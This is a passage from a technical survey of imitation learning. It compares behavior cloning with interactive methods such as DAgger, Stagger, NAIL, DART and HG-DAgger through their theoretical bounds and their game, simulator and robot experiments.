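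In this literature, $H$ is the horizon, $\mu$ is recoverability, and reward replaces cost. $R$ is the largest total reward possible in one run. It is 1 if the task rewards only final success, and $H$ if every step can give a reward of up to 1. The shortfall is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's, $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$.

### Counting mistakes by the run

Suppose the expert and every policy in the class $\Pi$ are deterministic, meaning each always chooses the same action in the same state. Behavior cloning then selects a policy that reproduces every recorded action, and at least one such policy exists because $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy. But a bad policy could also fit the recordings by luck.

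Take a policy that would depart from the expert at some point in a fraction $p$ of the expert's runs. The chance that $n$ recorded runs reveal no disagreement is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. Across all the policies in the class, the chance that any policy this bad survives is at most $|\Pi|e^{-pn}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ gives

$$p = \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} .$$

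With a million policies, $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 recorded runs, $p$ is about 0.017, so the cloned policy would depart from the expert in at most about 1.7 percent of the expert's runs, however long they are.

The fraction of runs with at least one disagreement is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control. If both start from the same state and meet the same random events in the environment, their runs are identical until the first step at which they would choose differently. The error rate per step, however, can depend on who is in control. The cloned learner in the three-state example erred on 0.1 percent of the expert's states and 10 percent of its own, but it makes a mistake in 10 percent of runs in both cases.

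A run without a disagreement earns what the expert would have earned, and a run with one loses at most $R$, so the shortfall is at most $Rp$. Foster and colleagues prove a version that also allows randomised policies in the class:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} .$$

Their training loss is the logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the policy assigns to the recorded action. Summed over a run, it measures how unlikely the policy was to produce all the expert's actions in that run, so minimising it fits whole runs instead of separate steps. If every policy in the class is deterministic, minimising logarithmic loss selects the same policies as minimising the number of mistakes, and the improvement comes entirely from the analysis.

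The older calculation bounded the average error per step by about $\log|\Pi|/n$ and then multiplied by $RH$. For an engineer who can accept a shortfall of 10 on a 100-step task with $R = 100$ and the million policies above, it gives about 16,800 demonstrations, while the argument by runs gives about 170. The three-state learner still loses almost 10, but the argument by runs shows that far fewer demonstrations are enough to rule it out.

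If the task gives a reward only for success, the number of demonstrations required for behavior cloning does not grow with the horizon. If every step can give a reward of 1, the number grows linearly, a rate theorists had previously established only for interactive methods. The corresponding guarantee for DAgger is of order $\mu H\log|\Pi|/n$, which is better than behavior cloning's only if $\mu$ is below 1.

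### Why interaction cannot improve on this in general

Foster and colleagues show that no interactive algorithm can do better on every task, though one might still do better on some. For any number of runs $n$, they construct a task with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and $\mu = 1$ on which every algorithm, interactive or not, has an expected shortfall of at least a constant times $H/n$.

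A simple task of this kind shows why. Suppose that each run has a $1/n$ chance of starting in a rare state and staying there for all $H$ steps, and that the two candidate policies differ only in that state. About 37 percent of the time, $n$ runs will not include the rare state. The learner then has to guess, and a wrong guess adds a loss of 1 per step. A live expert doesn't help, because the learner's own runs reach the state no more often than the expert's do.

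Under this result, interaction can still help in particular cases. When each step has its own policy, as in forward training, the logarithm of the class size grows in proportion to $H$, and behavior cloning's shortfall on a task with rewards at every step is again quadratic in the horizon. Foster and colleagues show that a version of DAgger with logarithmic loss replaces $R$ by $\mu$ in this setting, a large gain when mistakes are easy to undo. They add that virtually all practical imitation learning shares parameters across steps, so this exception matters less in practice.

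A learner can also benefit from seeking information in states the expert never visits. Suppose the rare-start task also had a state that reveals which candidate policy is the expert's. An algorithm that deliberately visits that state needs only a handful of runs, however long the task is. DAgger does no better than it did without the state, because it never explores on purpose.

Randomised experts weaken the guarantee for both sides. If the expert sometimes turns left and sometimes right in the same state, one disagreement no longer eliminates a policy. The learner has to estimate how often the expert does each, and telling 50 percent from 51 percent takes thousands of observations. The shortfall then falls with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$:

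$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}} + \frac{R\log n\,\log|\Pi|}{n} .$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor", and the formula omits $\delta$. The quantity $\sigma^2$ adds up, over the steps, how much the expert's expected total reward varies with the expert's random choices. It never exceeds $R^2$ and is zero for a deterministic expert. If each step can give a reward of 1 and $\sigma^2$ is close to $H^2$, the number of demonstrations needed grows with $H^2$ again. The same lower bound applies to interactive methods, so randomness alone is no reason to query the expert live. If no single action raises or lowers the expert's expected total reward by more than a constant, $\sigma^2$ grows only in proportion to $H$, and so does the number of demonstrations needed.

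The results so far assume that the expert's policy is in the policy class. When it is not, the loss depends on how one measures the mismatch. If the best policy in the class errs on a fraction $\epsilon_{\text{apx}}$ of the expert's steps, behavior cloning that minimises the number of mistakes can lose $RH\epsilon_{\text{apx}}$, so the horizon is again a factor in the loss. Foster and colleagues leave open how much interaction helps in this case.

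### Paying by the label

An expert who labels a learner's whole 1,000-step run gives 1,000 answers, many of them nearly identical. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) therefore counts labelled states instead of runs. Its algorithm Stagger, short for State-wise DAgger, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, and asks the expert for the action in that state only. It then updates the policy and repeats. The update keeps a weight on every policy in the class and lowers the weights of those that gave the expert's action a low probability. At the end, Stagger picks one of its past policies at random and uses it for a whole run.

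With $B$ policies in the class and $N$ labels, the shortfall is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\mu H \cdot \frac{\log B + 2\log(1/\delta)}{N} .$$

This is the DAgger bound $uT\epsilon$ with an explicit value for $\epsilon$. The error on a random state from the learner's own runs falls to about $\log B/N$, and an error at any of the $H$ steps widens the gap to the expert by at most $\mu$.

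To compare this with behavior cloning, let $C$ be the price of one interactive label when one state and action in an ordinary demonstration costs 1. Li and Zhang expect $C$ to be at least 1. The money spent on $N$ labels would buy $CN$ recorded steps, or $CN/H$ complete demonstrations. Substituting this number into behavior cloning's guarantee gives $RH\log B/(CN)$. Stagger's guarantee is better when

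$$\frac{\mu H\log B}{N} < \frac{RH\log B}{CN}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad C < \frac{R}{\mu} .$$

Both bounds omit constants, so $C$ should be well below $R/\mu$ before anyone relies on the difference. With $H = R = 1000$, $\mu = 10$, $C = 5$, $\log B = 10$ and $N = 100{,}000$, Stagger's bound is about 1. The same budget buys 500 demonstrations, which give a bound of about 20. The two bounds would be equal if an interactive label cost 100 times as much as a recorded step.

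This is compatible with the lower bound of Foster and colleagues. In the rare-start task, one label in the rare state is enough to learn what the expert does there, and the other 999 labels in the same run add nothing. Stagger spreads 100,000 labels over 100,000 runs, each with its own start, while the 500 demonstrations cover only 500 starts.

Li and Zhang assume that letting the learner act is free, so their accounting leaves out those runs. At 25 steps a second, a 1,000-step run lasts 40 seconds, so 100,000 runs take about 46 days, while the 500 demonstrations take under six hours. That may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a road with a safety driver. They also note that a person who takes over and corrects a short stretch may label it with less effort than someone answering separate queries, which their single price $C$ doesn't capture. The theorem covers only discrete actions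 and a deterministic expert whose policy is in the class.

Most projects already have some demonstrations, and an early learner trained only on queries may fail before it reaches any state worth labelling. Warm-Stagger discards every policy that contradicts the existing demonstrations and then runs Stagger on the rest. With $N_{\text{off}}$ demonstrations and $N_{\text{int}}$ interactive labels, its shortfall is of order

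$$\min\left(\frac{R\log\tilde B}{N_{\text{off}}},\ \frac{\mu H\log B_{\text{bc}}}{N_{\text{int}}}\right),$$

omitting $\delta$. Here $B_{\text{bc}}$ is the number of policies left after the demonstrations, and $\tilde B$ counts the policies one could build by choosing a member of the class separately for each step. Since $\tilde B$ can be as large as $B^H$, the guarantee from demonstrations may be $H$ times weaker than behavior cloning's own. Li and Zhang suspect that a sharper proof would remove this factor.

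In a task modelled on driving along a cliff edge, combining demonstrations with expert queries can do far better than using either alone. On the edge, any wrong action sends the car over, and the run is lost. The expert occasionally drifts onto a safe slope beside the road and steers back. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, and a driver who doesn't know the way out stays there until the run ends. The expert never enters the rest area, so demonstrations never include it. Behavior cloning can avoid getting stuck there only by learning the correct action on nearly the whole slope. Stagger, starting without demonstrations, keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen much of the edge.

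Warm-Stagger learns to handle the edge from demonstrations, enters the rest area by mistake and asks once how to leave. With $S$ states, its total cost is of order $S + C$. Behavior cloning can still have a shortfall proportional to $H$ at a cost of order $HS$, and so can Stagger at a cost of order $HSC$. For $S = 1000$, $H = 100$ and $C = 5$, the three costs are about 1,000, 100,000 and 500,000. Li and Zhang designed the task to separate the methods, but a task could plausibly combine a dangerous region that the expert knows well with a harmless trap that only the learner falls into.

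### An expert who sometimes gets it wrong

In the analyses so far, the learner tries to match whatever the expert does, mistakes included. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, instead require the learner to do as well as a clean expert while seeing only a noisy version of it. At each step, the noisy expert takes the clean expert's action with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution $\nu$.

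Noise in the expert's actions does more harm in demonstrations than in answers to queries, because a wrong action in a demonstration changes the states that follow. If each action has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, only about one 100-step demonstration in 170 contains no wrong actions, so examples of what to do late in a correctly performed task are scarce. When the learner acts and the expert only labels, a wrong label doesn't change the state, and the learner can collect more labels in the same region of states.

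Sriraman and colleagues measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between the runs of the clean expert and the runs of the learner, which is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. For a deterministic clean expert, the shortfall is at most a constant times $R$ times this distance. The offline bound on it is of order

$$(1+\eta)(1-\eta)^{-H-2}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

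even if the learner knows $\eta$ and $\nu$ exactly. Compared with a clean expert, 5 percent noise multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by about 200 at 100 steps and about 33,000 at 200 steps. They also prove that no offline algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

Their algorithm for a deterministic expert with unknown noise, NAILGUN, lets the learner take the action it currently rates most probable and asks the noisy expert for a label at every step. It needs an upper limit $\alpha$ on the noise level and an upper limit $\rho$ on the probability that the noise distribution gives to any one action. The expert then gives the correct answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$ and any particular wrong answer with probability at most $\alpha\rho$. The correct answer is the most frequent one if $1-\alpha > \alpha\rho$, or equivalently $\alpha(1+\rho) < 1$, which is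 the condition in their theorem. The expected distance is then at most of order

$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{(1-\alpha(1+\rho))^2\,n} .$$

The horizon does not appear in the interactive bound. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\rho = 0.01$, $\log|\Pi| = 10$ and a target distance of 0.1, that bound gives about 110 runs, ignoring constants. The offline bound gives about 20,000 demonstrations for a horizon of 100 steps.

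The advantage is less clear for randomised experts. A companion algorithm, NAIL, needs of the order of $H^2\log|\Pi|/(\epsilon^2(1-\eta)^2)$ runs to reach a distance $\epsilon$, and it has to know the noise distribution. With the same numbers, this is about 11 million runs at 100 steps, more than the 3.5 million demonstrations in the corresponding offline bound. At 200 steps, NAIL needs 44 million runs, fewer than the 600 million demonstrations in the offline bound.

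The noise model describes people only roughly. A tired supervisor may give the same wrong answer every time, which breaks the condition on $\rho$. The protection that labelling offers also carries over only partly to takeovers, because an expert's wrong action then moves the system. The recorded stretch therefore has the same weakness as a noisy demonstration, though over fewer steps.

Sriraman and colleagues also tested the idea on language models. In on-policy distillation, a student model trains on its own outputs, which a teacher scores token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). The student usually samples those outputs at random, but in a practical version of NAIL it always picks its most probable next token. One task was adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher that went wrong with probability 0.2 at each token and produced only noise after its first error. The two NAIL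 variants reached perfect accuracy, while training on the teacher's outputs and standard on-policy distillation both failed, even after more than a million teacher queries. On school mathematics problems, the teacher was a small Gemma model made so random that it answered none correctly, and only one NAIL variant learned anything from it. These experiments used small models and artificial noise, and the mathematics test falls outside the theory because the student was smaller than the teacher.

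### Copying what matters instead of every action

An expert's policy can be hard to represent in ways that don't affect how well it does the task. If two doors lead to equally good corridors, the expert may choose between them by a rule too intricate for the learner to express. Foster and colleagues gave a two-step example in which the expert's first action follows a very complex random rule and its second follows a simple one. DAgger can skip copying the first action and learn to correct for it at the second, while behavior cloning has to learn the complex rule.

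Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, turn this into a general result. They assume the learner can represent the expert's value function, which is the $Q^*$ of the DAgger analysis measured in reward instead of cost. AggreVaTe also uses this quantity but has to observe or estimate the costs, whereas the learner in Viano and Moulin's setting observes only the expert's actions.

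Their algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning), works through the task one step at a time, as forward training does, but at each step it alternates between two calculations rather than fitting a policy directly to the expert's actions. The first finds the candidate value function that gives the expert's actions the largest advantage over the learner's, and the second shifts the learner toward the actions that function rates highly. The true value function is among the candidates, so once none of them shows a meaningful advantage for the expert, the learner earns nearly as much as the expert, even if it takes different actions.

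The number of expert queries depends on the number of candidate value functions, not on the complexity of the expert's policy. The bound is still very large, growing with the fifth power of the horizon and the fourth power of the ratio between the largest total reward and the acceptable shortfall. It grows only logarithmically with the number of actions and the number of candidates. For 10 steps, an acceptable shortfall of a tenth of the largest reward, and logarithmic factors of 2 for the actions and 10 for the candidates, the bound is 20 billion queries, ignoring constants. Variants in the same paper improve the dependence on the acceptable shortfall. The theorem matters mainly because no offline method can offer a comparable guarantee.

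Viano and colleagues prove that limit using tasks with two steps and only two candidate value functions, where every offline algorithm needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states. A learner that takes the door the expert avoids enters a room with no demonstrations, and the two candidates may differ there. An offline learner would therefore have to memorise the expert's door from every starting point. With a live expert, the learner can find out which candidate is right by asking one question in the unfamiliar room. Knowing only the reward function is not enough even with interaction, because the learner still has to find out which actions lead to the rewarding states.

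A learner trained this way matches the expert's score but not its behaviour. That may be a drawback where people have to predict what the system will do, such as in traffic.

### Continuous actions

The argument by runs requires the learner to choose exactly the expert's action. No learner can do this with continuous actions such as steering angles, so every run contains a disagreement and the bound is useless. Small deviations can also compound. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the learner's error over a run can be exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the expert's recordings. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) restate this result and look for remedies in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*.

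A one-dimensional system shows how this can happen. Let the state be a distance $x$ from the target, and let each step change it to $1.5x + u$, where $u$ is the action. With no action, the distance grows by half at every step. The expert chooses $u = -x$, which halves the distance each time. Suppose the recordings start at $x = 0.001$ and the learner has acquired $u = -0.4x$. On the recordings, its actions differ from the expert's by at most 0.0006. But under its own control, $x$ grows by 10 percent a step and reaches nearly 14 after 100 steps. A few exact recordings would be enough to recover the expert's rule here, because it is linear. The lower bound concerns families of smooth, nonlinear systems in which no algorithm can recover enough from the expert's recordings alone.

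Imitation is easier in a system where deviations die out without any control, but errors can still compound. The lower bound for such systems applies to every method that returns a smooth policy that reacts to the current state at each step and has at most a fixed amount of randomness. The policy's own reactions can destabilise a system that would have settled by itself.

Action chunking avoids this. The learner observes the state, then plays the next $\ell$ actions without observing it again. For example, consider a system that changes $x$ to $0.9x + u$, and a learner that plays $u = 0.2x$. If the learner reacts at every step, $x$ grows by 10 percent a step, so a deviation multiplies by almost 14,000 in 100 steps. Suppose the learner instead plans ten actions at once, using a wrong internal model of the system with 0.5 in place of 0.9. It then expects $x$ to shrink by 30 percent a step and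 plans smaller and smaller actions. The real $x$ falls to about 0.67 times its starting value after ten steps and about 0.02 times after 100, because the system's own stability shrinks the deviation while each plan runs.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a long enough chunk of actions, the error over a whole run is at most a constant times the error on the expert's recordings, however long the run. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system. The learner's policy must be stable on the learner's own model, but the model need not be accurate. Ordinary training does not guarantee this stability, and Zhang and colleagues leave ways of enforcing it to future work. The learner also has to execute the whole chunk, because predicting ten actions and executing only one does not remove the exponential growth in error.

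Robot arms often satisfy the stability condition because their commands are target positions for the hand, which a fast low-level controller tracks. Chunking increases errors on the unstable system above because a deviation grows almost 58-fold in ten steps without feedback.

For unstable systems, the remedy is to change the demonstrations. While the expert acts, the system adds a small random disturbance to each action before executing it, and the recording keeps the action the expert intended. On the unstable system above, disturbances of up to 0.1 push $x$ as far as 0.2 from the target. The learner's mistaken rule is then wrong by up to 0.12 on the recordings, which training can detect. The disturbances explore most strongly the directions in which errors grow fastest, so uniform noise suffices without any knowledge of the learner's mistakes. If half the demonstrations are disturbed and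 half are clean, the guarantee is

$$\text{error over a run} \;\lesssim\; \frac{H}{\sigma_u^2}\times\text{error on the recordings},$$

where $\sigma_u$ is the size of the disturbance and $\lesssim$ also hides constants that describe the system. The clean half is necessary because disturbances shift the recorded states, and training on those alone can leave an error that more data does not remove.

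The guarantee requires smooth dynamics and policies, a small enough disturbance, and an expert who recovers from disturbances. This last condition is the continuous counterpart of small $\mu$. A person or planner still has to perform the demonstrations, but only once, before any training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, near-optimal imitation doesn't require repeated interaction. They did not measure what interaction would add, and they caution that uniform noise may be unsuitable for delicate manipulation.

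### Which assumption favours which side

| Assumption | Favours | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete actions, deterministic expert in the class, shared parameters, cost counted by run | Behavior cloning, which interaction cannot beat in general | Foster and colleagues |
| As above, but a separate policy for each step and small $\mu$ | Interaction | Foster and colleagues |
| Randomised expert in the class, shared parameters | Neither in general | Foster and colleagues |
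| Cost counted by label, $C$ well below $R/\mu$, free learner runs | Interaction, or a mixture | Li and Zhang |
| Noisy expert, long task | Interaction by labelling | Sriraman and colleagues |
| Learner can represent the expert's values but not its policy | Interaction | Viano and colleagues |
| Continuous actions, system stable without control | Demonstrations with action chunking | Zhang and colleagues |
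| Continuous actions, unstable but smooth system | Demonstrations with added disturbances | Zhang and colleagues |

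## Experiments in games and simulators with an expert that labels every state

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in 2011 on two video games and a handwriting task. One game was Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game. The track they used floats in space, so a kart that drives off the edge falls, and the game puts it back in the middle. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and the learner set the steering five times a second from a screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Its policy was a linear controller, a weighted sum of the pixels' colour values with about 1,400 weights. A human expert supplied the correct joystick position for each image.

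Each of the 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 images. Behavior cloning, trained on laps that the expert drove, fell as often after many laps as after a few. Ross and colleagues attribute this to the expert's laps being nearly identical and containing no recoveries. SMILe still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds, partly because of the poor policies in its mixture. DAgger, with the expert in control only in round 1, almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15, or roughly 50 minutes of labelled driving.

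In Super Mario Bros., Mario runs through a stage, jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies. The expert was a planner that could read the game's internal state and simulate exactly what each action would do. The learner's input was only the area around Mario in the last four images and a few facts about his recent actions and condition. Four linear classifiers, one per button, chose which buttons to press. The score was the distance Mario covered before he died, finished the stage or used up 60 seconds. The stages were random and averaged 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

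The cloned policy often left Mario pressed against an obstacle, where he can stay until time runs out. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its recordings never showed what to do when pressed against one, and more recordings did not help. DAgger's learner also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner labelled those positions and later policies jumped free.

The mixing weight $\beta_i$ is the expert's share of control during data collection. Halving it every round gave an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the expert acted only in round 1. Ross and colleagues suggest that a little expert control helps by freeing Mario when he is stuck, so the early rounds collect more than repeated images of one obstacle. But the gap is less than 2 percent, and halving was the best of nine schedules they tried, so this is weak evidence for any particular schedule.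 Learning was much slower with $\beta_i = 0.9^{\,i-1}$. In round 20, the expert still chose about 14 percent of the actions and the average distance was still rising.

The handwriting task was to read about 6,600 words letter by letter, with the guess at the previous letter as an extra input. The expert's labels were the correct letters. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82 percent of characters right. Adding the previous letter, but always supplying the correct one in training, raised this to 83.6 percent. DAgger trained with the learner's own guesses as that input and reached 85.5 percent, making about 12 percent fewer errors than the previous classifier. The gain is small because a wrong guess changes only 26 of the 154 inputs for the next letter and does not change the image.

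### Cloning over longer tasks

Linear policies were unlikely to copy these experts fully, especially a planner that used information the learner lacked. Foster and colleagues removed that obstacle in the experiments that accompany their theory. They used neural networks as experts and gave each learner the same architecture with fresh random weights, so a perfect copy was always possible in principle. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards to keep the expert's average total constant. With this scaling and a fixed error rate per step, a loss that would otherwise grow with the square of the horizon would be ten times larger at 500 steps than at 50.

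For a given number of demonstrations, the shortfall of behavior cloning stayed roughly flat as the horizon grew in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure that has to walk to the right, and shrank in BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. Foster and colleagues conjecture that this is because longer demonstrations contain more data. A 500-step run has ten times as many examples as a 50-step run, and in these two tasks the expert's rule is no harder to learn over a longer run.

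In their text task, by contrast, the shortfall rose with string length. A small language model had to complete a string of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, and it received a reward only if the whole string was valid. Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to the expert's rule becoming more complex as strings get longer. A rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the expert network's weights, rose too. In a simple driving game where a collision ends any chance of reward, both the shortfall and this measure rose only slightly. These results fit their explanation, but they did not vary complexity separately from length, so some compounding of errors remains possible.

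They also checked whether held-out recordings predict performance. On Walker2d with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps, the logarithmic loss on held-out expert runs tracked the reward closely. Squared error predicted reward less well, because policies with nearly the same held-out error earned quite different rewards. So whether the driving example's warning about held-out recordings applies depends partly on the loss measured and on whether the learner can copy the expert.

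These experiments show that cloning does not necessarily get worse on longer tasks. Because none of them included DAgger, they do not show whether interaction would have reached the same score with less data.

### One label from each run

Li and Zhang made that comparison on four simulated walking and running robots (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D), with 1,000 steps per run. The expert and learner were again networks of the same design. Behavior cloning received the expert's steps in order, one run after another. Stagger received one expert label from each of the learner's runs. Li and Zhang averaged the results over ten repetitions.

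With half as many labels, Stagger matched or beat behavior cloning on several tasks. Its advantage was clearer on the harder tasks than on Ant and Hopper. On Walker2D, interaction was estimated to remain worthwhile even if each interactive label counted as three recorded steps. When each counted as two, Warm-Stagger, which splits the budget between demonstrations and interactive labels, outperformed both Stagger and behavior cloning if the split was suitable.

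The label budgets in this comparison were very small, at 400 for Hopper and Ant and 1,200 for the other two tasks. Since a full run has 1,000 steps, the cloned policies on Hopper and Ant learned from less than half of one demonstration. Stagger's 400 labels came from 400 separate runs, or up to 400,000 simulated steps, which don't count toward the budget. Li and Zhang report the same trends at 2,000 and 4,000 labels, but even these budgets equal only two and four full demonstrations.

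Li and Zhang also tested Tragger, a version that labels every state in a run, which is closer to the original DAgger. For the same number of labels, it did much worse than Stagger on Ant and HalfCheetah, and in many cases worse than behavior cloning. A policy early in training soon gets into a useless position, and the expert then has to label the rest of the run. On Hopper and Walker2D, the simulator stops a run once the robot's condition is bad enough, so fewer labels are wasted, and Tragger's performance was closer to Stagger's. They suggest a compromise of labelling perhaps 50 states per run.

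In a simulated cliff-edge task with 200 states on the edge, 1,000 on the slope and 100 steps per run, Tragger, which labels whole runs, performed almost identically to Stagger. Behavior cloning did badly even when its demonstrations covered 80 percent of the slope.

### Why the results differ

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) isolated one of the causes in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. They generated 100 random grids of 15 by 15 squares, each with a goal and scattered penalty squares, and gave the robot a 16 percent chance of making a different move from the one its policy selected. The expert was the optimal policy, computed for each grid. With a linear classifier as the learner, DAgger beat behavior cloning, though neither matched the expert. With decision trees up to 100 levels deep, both reached the expert's score at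 the same rate. When the expert's label was random 30 percent of the time, both still did so but needed more data.

The tasks were the same in both cases, so the change comes from the policy class, which is consistent with Spencer and colleagues' analysis of when behavior cloning suffices. The policy class probably explains most of the contrast between Tux Kart and Walker2d.

The amount of data also matters. Foster and colleagues and Li and Zhang both trained networks with two layers of 64 units on a version of the walking task, and both learners could represent the expert. But Foster and colleagues used 500 demonstrations of 500 steps, or 250,000 examples, while Li and Zhang were limited to 1,200 examples. A learner that can represent the expert is still likely to make mistakes after about one demonstration, so corrections remain valuable.

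The experiments also measure different things. Foster and colleagues fixed the number of demonstrations and measured how the shortfall changes with the horizon, while Li and Zhang fixed the horizon and measured how the score changes with the number of labels. Cloning's shortfall can stay flat as the horizon grows, even if cloning needs twice as many labels as Stagger at a fixed horizon.

### When corrections mislead the learner

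DAgger can do worse than behavior cloning when the policy class is limited. In another simulation by Laskey and colleagues, a point moves across a plane towards a goal, and it is four times as heavy in one region as elsewhere. The expert has a separate steering rule for each region, and its own path stays in the light one. The learner can represent only a single linear rule. Behavior cloning matched the expert because the expert's path required only one rule. DAgger's learner strayed into the heavy region, received labels that followed the other rule, and had to fit a single rule to both sets of labels. It never reached the expert's performance.

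They also prove that DAgger can settle on the wrong policy even with unlimited data. In a three-step task, for example, the learner has only two policies, "always left" and "always right". The expert goes left at the start, but one time in four it slips and ends up on the right-hand branch, where the correct action is right at both remaining steps. If the only initial demonstration contains a slip, its labels are left, right, right, so the learner adopts "always right". Every run then follows the right-hand branch and adds the same three labels.

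The policy "always right" makes one mistake per run, while "always left" would average half a mistake. The learner gets stuck with "always right" one time in four if it starts with one demonstration, but only one time in 256 if it starts with four. DAgger's guarantee still holds, because "always right" is the best policy on the states the learner has collected.

So corrections are most useful when recovering from a mistake takes much the same skill as doing the task, as when steering a kart back to the middle of a track. Undoing a bad push in a pile of objects may take a different skill.

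### Labelling without control

The experts so far were programs or stored answers, except for the person who labelled Tux Kart. The Mario planner supplied about 100,000 labels over 20 rounds. At the game's rate of five decisions a second, a person would need more than five and a half hours without a break to give that many. Each Walker2d label is six numbers that control the joints of a simulated body, which a person could hardly supply at all. In Stagger, the expert has to give the right action for an isolated moment.

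Laskey and colleagues had ten Berkeley students who were familiar with robotics train a physical robot, to test how well people label. The robot arm, which could rotate and extend, had to push one object at least 10 centimetres clear of three others, using images from an overhead camera. Each student trained two neural-network policies, each on 60 runs. For one policy, the student performed all 60 runs by driving the arm with a game controller. For the other, the student performed 20 runs and then labelled 40 of the learner's runs in two rounds, watching each on video at half speed and marking the correct movement with a mouse.

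On 30 new arrangements of the objects, the policies trained on demonstrations succeeded about 60 percent of the time and those trained on labelled data about 40 percent. The labelled data were also harder to learn, with an average error on held-out runs of 3.4 millimetres in extension and 0.014 radians in rotation, compared with 2.1 millimetres and 0.009 radians for demonstrations. This could be because the learner's states required more complicated movements or because the labels were inconsistent.

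A follow-up with five of the students suggests that inconsistent labels were at least part of the problem. Each student drove the arm through five demonstrations, then tried to reproduce the same movements in the labelling interface. The correlation between the two sets of actions was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extension. Both sets were for the same states, so unfamiliar positions could not explain the mismatch. Some of it may come from using a mouse instead of a controller, but a learner would receive the wrong labels either way.

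These results are a reason for caution about the simulated test with 30 percent random labels, because a person's misjudgements of how far the arm should move may not be random. The Tux Kart expert seems to have coped, perhaps because steering is a single number and its effect on a kart is easy to predict. It is harder to predict how a push will move four touching objects.

### Disturbing the expert instead

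Disturbing people's commands while they demonstrate is one way to record recoveries and still keep people in control. Zhang and colleagues later analysed this method for unstable systems. It resembles the deliberate swerves that Pomerleau rejected, except that software causes the swerve and nobody has to switch the recording off. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) fitted the disturbances to the learner's own errors.

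The noise should resemble the mistakes that the trained policy will make, but nobody knows those mistakes before training. DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) therefore works in rounds. It collects some demonstrations, trains a policy, and compares the policy's actions with the expert's in the recorded states. Write $\hat\Sigma$ for the average of the squared differences, as a matrix that also records which errors tend to occur together. The noise for the next round has covariance

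$$\Sigma = \frac{\alpha}{T\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma ,$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)$ is the sum of the average squared errors over all the controls, and $\alpha$ is a guess at the final policy's total squared error over a run of $T$ steps. If the policy errs by about 0.2 in steering and 0.05 in speed, the noise is four times as large in steering as in speed. The guess $\alpha$ sets the overall level. The next policy trains on all the demonstrations so far, as in DAgger, but the learner never controls the robot during data collection.

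On four simulated walking and running tasks with a program as the expert, DART performed as well as DAgger. On the most complex task, Humanoid, it needed as little as a third of DAgger's computing time. During data collection, the expert lost only 5 percent of its usual reward when DART disturbed it, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80 percent less than the expert. Falls do no damage in simulation, but a physical robot would fall much more often with DAgger.

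Laskey and colleagues then had four people train a Toyota robot to reach an object in clutter by pushing other objects aside, and DART improved performance by 62 percent on average over behavior cloning. The group was small and there was only one task, but the method gave people a job they could do well. The theory behind DART assumes that noise does not change how the expert behaves, which Laskey and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for people. They also expect no benefit from noise if the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data, the same condition under which DAgger's advantage disappeared on the grids.

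## Robot experiments in which a person decides when to take over

DART collects data without letting the learner act, so it has to estimate the learner's mistakes. With human gating, the learner acts while a person watches and can take over. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), short for human-gated DAgger, sets out the standard version.

### Why DAgger is hard on a human expert

DAgger can let a partly trained policy drive a real car. With a mixing weight $\beta$ above zero, the expert controls some steps, but control is assigned at random at each step. The person's steering wheel works only on some steps, which feels like a delay between the wheel and the car. People are sensitive to such delays and change how they steer, so their labels no longer represent their normal driving. Kelly and colleagues add that switching between two controllers can cause instability even when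 each is stable on its own.

Raising $\beta$ gives the person more control, but at $\beta = 1$ the method is behavior cloning. Nobody can know the right schedule for $\beta$ in advance, and trying several on a real car is slow and risky.

Labelling is also laborious on a robot arm. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) give the example of a 30-second task with 20 commands a second, where an expert would have to label 600 states after every run. At two seconds a label, that would take 20 minutes. Failed runs may also damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue, as Gao and colleagues point out.

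### HG-DAgger: the gate, the dataset and the threshold

In HG-DAgger, the action in round $i$ is

$$\pi_i = g(s)\,\pi^*(s) + (1-g(s))\,\hat\pi_i(o),$$

where $g(s)$ is 1 if the person judges state $s$ unsafe and 0 otherwise, and $o$ is what the learner observes of that state. The person may see more than the learner does. Control stays with the person until they hand it back, so the labels come from uninterrupted driving with a working wheel.

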